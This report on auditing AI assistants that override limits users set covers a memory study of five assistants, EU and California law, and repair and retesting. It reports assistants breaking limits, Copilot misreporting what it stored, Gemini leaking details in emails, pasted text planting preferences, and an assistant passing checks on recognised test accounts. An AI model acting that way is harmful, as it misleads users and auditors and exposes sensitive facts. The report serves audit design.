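| Cause of the override | Operator with logs and experiments | Appointed auditor | Outside researchers | Users who complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit never reached the model | Yes, from the saved prompt | Yes, if the operator shares the prompt | Only roughly, by switching memory features off | No |
| The model had the limit and ignored it | Yes, from the saved prompt | Yes, if the operator shares the prompt | No | No |
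| Other users' choices outweighed it | Partly, by rerunning the request without popularity data | Only if they can order reruns | Rarely | No |
| The user's own history outweighed it | Yes, by rerunning the request without the history | Only if they can order reruns | Yes, with accounts that differ only in history | They may suspect it |
| Someone paid for the suggestion | Yes, by rerunning the request without sponsored items | Only if they can order reruns | Only if the service labels it | Only if the service labels it |

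The operator has the best evidence. Suppose the user in recovery reports that a Singapore plan included a cocktail bar, and the saved prompt contains their limit. The operator can rerun the request 1,000 times unchanged, then 1,000 times for each suspected influence with that influence removed. The numbers below are invented.

| Version of the request | Plans that include a bar |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 120 |
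| Without booking counts | 30 |
| Without the user's old bar receipts | 115 |
| Without sponsored listings | 118 |

Booking counts, which reflect other users' choices, explain most of these failures. The remaining 30 may come from preferences the model learned in training, which a rerun can't remove. For the rerun, the operator also needs the model version from that day, because a newer one may behave differently.

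But the operator has an interest in the result. **An appointed auditor**, such as a firm hired to examine the service, is more independent but may see only what the operator provides. The auditor should therefore choose which conversations to examine and test whether the logs are complete by using the service from their own accounts. If they state 50 limits from ordinary-looking accounts and all 50 appear in the logs, they can be 95% confident that the logs miss fewer than about 6% of such limits.

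**Outside researchers** can use matched accounts, as in the TikTok study, or chats donated by volunteers. Matched accounts can show that an assistant overrides limits and how often it does so under the test's conditions. Donated chats contain limits that real people set, although donors may not be typical users. With either method, researchers see the assistant's answer but not the full prompt the model received, so they can't tell whether the software dropped the limit or the model failed to follow it.

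Users' complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they can't provide a failure rate, as the Replika reviews showed. A button for reporting a broken limit should attach a reference number to the complaint so that the operator can find the records behind the reported answer.

### Records and their privacy cost

An operator needs six kinds of record to trace an override. The example below is invented.

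| Record | Entry for the Singapore plan |
|---|---|
| When the user set the limit | 3 March, in a chat message, confirmed the same day |
| Which version was in force | Version 2 of the limit, with the versions of the model and memory software and any experiment that included the user |
| What the software retrieved | Three notes about Singapore, but not the limit |
| Which check ran | The venue filter passed the plan, and the text check timed out |
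| What the user saw | A plan with a cocktail bar on the second evening |
| How the user responded | "I told you, no bars" |

According to the records, the search missed the limit, and the software showed the plan before the text check had finished. An operator who fixed only the search would still have a check that fails whenever the system is busy.

The operator needs the same records for a sample of relevant answers that respected the user's limit, because it can't calculate an override rate without them. It should not treat a user's silence as approval.

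Audit logs are sensitive. A list of people who have asked an assistant not to bring up alcohol, gambling or an ex-partner would interest advertisers, insurers and blackmailers, and a saved prompt can reveal much more about a person than the limit they set. If a user asks the assistant to forget a subject, the company may also delete it from the assistant's memory but keep it in the audit logs, which undermines the request.

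The operator can reduce this risk by keeping different records for different periods. It needs to keep each version of a user's limit for as long as the limit applies, because an override may happen a year after the user set it. It could delete full prompts after 90 days, except those linked to an open complaint, and keep only codes for what the software retrieved and which checks ran. Nobody could then rerun an older request exactly. Only people investigating a failure should have access to the logs, and the operator should keep them out of training data and advertising systems.

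Conversation logs often identify the user even after names are removed. Monthly totals for each kind of limit are safer, but they can't show whether ten overrides affected ten users or one user ten times. Giving each user a random code that changes every month would show the difference within each month. When a user asks the company to forget a subject, the company should delete the related logs and keep only the totals.

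### An audit of five assistants' memory

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) showed how much outsiders can learn about deployed assistants. In June and July 2026, they tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details such as a phone number, an illness or a job promotion. They chose unusual details so that an assistant that stated one had probably remembered it rather than guessed it.

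The researchers used software to type these details into conversations on each product's website, because the developer interfaces lack the memory feature. They then used it to ask about each detail directly ("Do you remember my…?") and indirectly, for example by requesting help with a task that needed it. They repeated the questions after deleting the chats but keeping the saved memory, and again 48 hours after deleting both. The audit took about 3,800 conversations.

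The table covers conversations in which the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. A detail counts as stored if it appeared at least once on the memory page or in an answer to a direct question. Replika's figures for stored details and for answers before deletion are calculated from the published averages.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details visible on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the detail, saved memory kept | Direct questions that revealed the detail, everything deleted |
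|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

A memory page is a poor guide to what an assistant has stored about a user. Someone who checks the page for "never suggest bars or drinks" may not find it, even though the assistant saved it. The page may also omit an old note about loving whisky that still affects the assistant's suggestions.

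Asking the assistant whether it still has a detail about a user is unreliable too. When asked directly, Copilot denied having a user's birth date, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt. An auditor should ask several times and in several ways before concluding that a detail is gone.

The deletion results are less clear. For Copilot, deleting everything hardly changed the answers in the table, but when the details had come from pasted text, the share of direct questions that revealed them fell from 33% to 2%. With only two invented people, one deletion that failed or took longer than 48 hours could explain much of the difference between these results. Every assistant revealed something after deletion in at least one version of the test, but a fair comparison of the companies would need more accounts and a longer wait.

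The pasted text contained phrases such as "remember this" and raised the share of details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%, although the user had asked only for help with the text, such as a summary. A forwarded email containing "remember, Sam loves wine bars" might add a false preference to what the service stores about Sam. An audit should therefore include pasted text that contradicts a limit the user has set.

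Jarin and colleagues also had Gemini send emails. Gemini revealed 59 of the 83 details to outside recipients at least once, and did so in 31.9% of attempts, although the user had not mentioned the details in that conversation. An assistant that declines a wine tasting for a user could similarly reveal that they are in recovery, so an audit should cover outgoing messages as well as suggestions.

The audit also shows that outside testing is easily disrupted. The researchers dropped Grok because its anti-bot defences blocked their software, and Meta AI and Perplexity because both removed their long-term memory features during the study.

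It tested whether assistants remember facts, not whether they obey limits. Remembering is often the failure in a privacy audit, but a boundary audit would look for limits that the assistant forgot or ignored. The same design could test this if the invented users stated limits and later asked for plans that could easily violate them. Changing the memory settings would give a rough idea of why the assistant kept or broke a limit. If it kept a limit until the researchers deleted the chats, it had probably relied on those chats and never saved the limit separately.

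Browser opt-out signals show how to make such a test repeatable. A browser with Global Privacy Control switched on sends every website the same machine-readable request not to sell or share the user's data. An auditor can load a site with the signal on and off, compare which advertising companies the browser contacts, and repeat the test a week later. Because the request is always the same, its wording can't cause differences between sites or visits. The method misses data that companies pass between their own servers, just as an auditor using a test account can't see an assistant's prompt. Assistants have no standard signal for "never suggest alcohol", so an auditor has to test several wordings.

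### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch court has ruled on whether a platform must remember a user's choice of feed. Facebook and Instagram let people switch to a feed that is not based on profiling, which uses data about a person to predict what they want. But the apps returned to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta over this under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022).

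On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they move around the app or close and reopen it, and to make the choice easier to find. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that choosing the other feed takes a deliberate act, and that moving between sections of an app isn't a deliberate decision to undo that choice. It also reasoned that making people choose "again and again" tires them out and infringes their autonomy. The same reasoning supports keeping a stated boundary when a user's behaviour seems to contradict it.

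Meta appealed, then withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law and argued mainly that the case was not urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which would accrue at €100,000 a day.

The ruling is provisional. Meta still disputes the breach and plans to contest it in full proceedings. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means, as the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament.

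The case doesn't settle whether a company may give a worse product to people who refuse profiling. Bits of Freedom complained that the feed without profiling lacked important features, but the appeal judges set this aside because the group had not attached a claim to it. The case also concerns how a platform chooses posts, not what they are about, so someone in recovery could have their choice of feed respected and still see beer in it.

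Checking whether Meta had obeyed the order was difficult. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") describes months of testing the apps. Two months after many users received the changes, at least 4% still had the old version. Meta was also showing different designs to different users to see which worked best. When testers saw the wrong screen, they couldn't tell whether they were seeing an experiment, a bug or the result of Meta carrying out the order for only some users. Meta could have answered this from a record of which version each account had. By August 2026, Bits of Freedom thought Meta appeared to be complying.

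### Which rules reach an assistant

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's extra duties apply by January 2027. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its global revenue (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

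| DSA rule | What it requires | How far it reaches ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design (Article 25) | No design that misleads users or undermines their choices | Uncertain, because it applies to online platforms and ChatGPT's designation is as a search engine |
| Choice of recommender (Article 27) | Where there are several options, an easy way to choose and change between them | Uncertain, for the same reason |
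| Option without profiling (Article 38) | At least one way to get recommendations that does not use profiling | Search, where it recommends content |
| Risk assessment and independent audit (Articles 34 and 37) | Assess and reduce risks such as harm to mental well-being, and submit to outside audits | Search, and possibly chat |
| Data access (Article 40) | Provide certain data to researchers | Search, and possibly chat |

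The Dutch order to remember a user's choice relied largely on Article 27, so the order might not apply to ChatGPT even if the Supreme Court upholds it. When Fabbri wrote in July 2026, the European Commission had not published an official interpretation of that article's rule on choice.

It is also unclear whether the law covers ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't, the audit would cover a cocktail bar that ChatGPT finds through a web search but could miss one it suggests without searching. Assistants built into platforms can come under the law another way, and X's chatbot Grok already faces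 an investigation.

Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data for studies of systemic risk. Because those risks include harm to physical and mental well-being, a study of assistants that break users' limits on alcohol or gambling could plausibly qualify. Other researchers can get only publicly accessible data, which presumably excludes users' chats and memories. The rules therefore help most with finding patterns across many users, and don't give an individual a right to learn why an assistant broke their limit.

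California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

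The California law excludes bots used only for customer service. It does not require chatbots to remember or respect limits that users set, so a Replika user whose companion keeps making advances after a refusal would need some other legal ground for a complaint. An early draft required regular third-party audits, but the enacted law instead requires a yearly report, starting in July 2027, that includes how many times the operator referred users to crisis services and excludes personal information. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that operators will need logs to produce these numbers. Such reports could also include how many stated limits a chatbot broke, but the law doesn't require this.

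A second California law, signed in September 2026, adds time limits for minors and requires safety plans for chatbots, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Operators must also alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The state, rather than the individual user, sets these limits, and they apply to everyone in a group.

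A developer who wants an assistant to respect users' stated boundaries will therefore have to adopt stricter rules than these laws clearly impose, and write those rules into contracts with auditors and suppliers.

### Repair, notice and retesting

The operator should decide what each finding will trigger before the audit starts, while nobody yet knows how expensive the response will be.

| Finding | Response |
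|---|---|
| One confirmed override | Trace it, correct that user's record if necessary, and search the logs for the same fault |
| The same fault affects several users | Undo the change that caused it, or block the whole category for affected users until a fix works |
| The records can't show the cause | Count the override anyway, add the missing record, and try to reproduce it with test accounts |

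In the Singapore example, auditors checking for similar faults would look for every answer where the user had a limit in force, the prompt lacked it, and the text check timed out. Most of those users won't have complained. Some may have seen nothing wrong because the model happened to suggest a museum, but their limits were unprotected too, and the repair has to cover them.

The operator should notify users whose limits the assistant broke. A message such as "we're sorry we suggested a cocktail bar" may reveal the limit to anyone who sees it on a locked phone, so the notice should say only that the assistant failed to follow one of the user's settings and link to a private page. On that page, the operator should give the date and cause, state whether the assistant shared anything with other people, and confirm that the limit is still in force, without asking whether the user wants to keep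 it. If the assistant also made a booking, the operator should offer to cancel it and refund any charge.

A fix isn't complete until it reaches everyone. Meta's remaining 4% was a small share but, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal observed, a significant number of people. An operator should check its logs for accounts still using the faulty version, including those in experiments, and should never leave a group without protection to measure the fix's effect.

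When the operator repeats its pre-release tests after an update, it should include a test for every failure the audit found. It should also keep permanent test accounts whose limits are months old. An old limit is most likely to disappear when an update converts old memories to a new format, and the operator can't test for this with new accounts.

Suppose the operator has 300 such accounts and sends one tempting request from each after an update. If the update has raised the override rate to 2%, the chance of seeing at least one override is 99.8%. If the rate is only 0.5%, the chance falls to 78%, so repeating the check daily with varied requests will catch smaller problems that the first run misses. The accounts should look ordinary to the rest of the system, because an assistant that treats them differently would pass the check while still overriding real users' limits.
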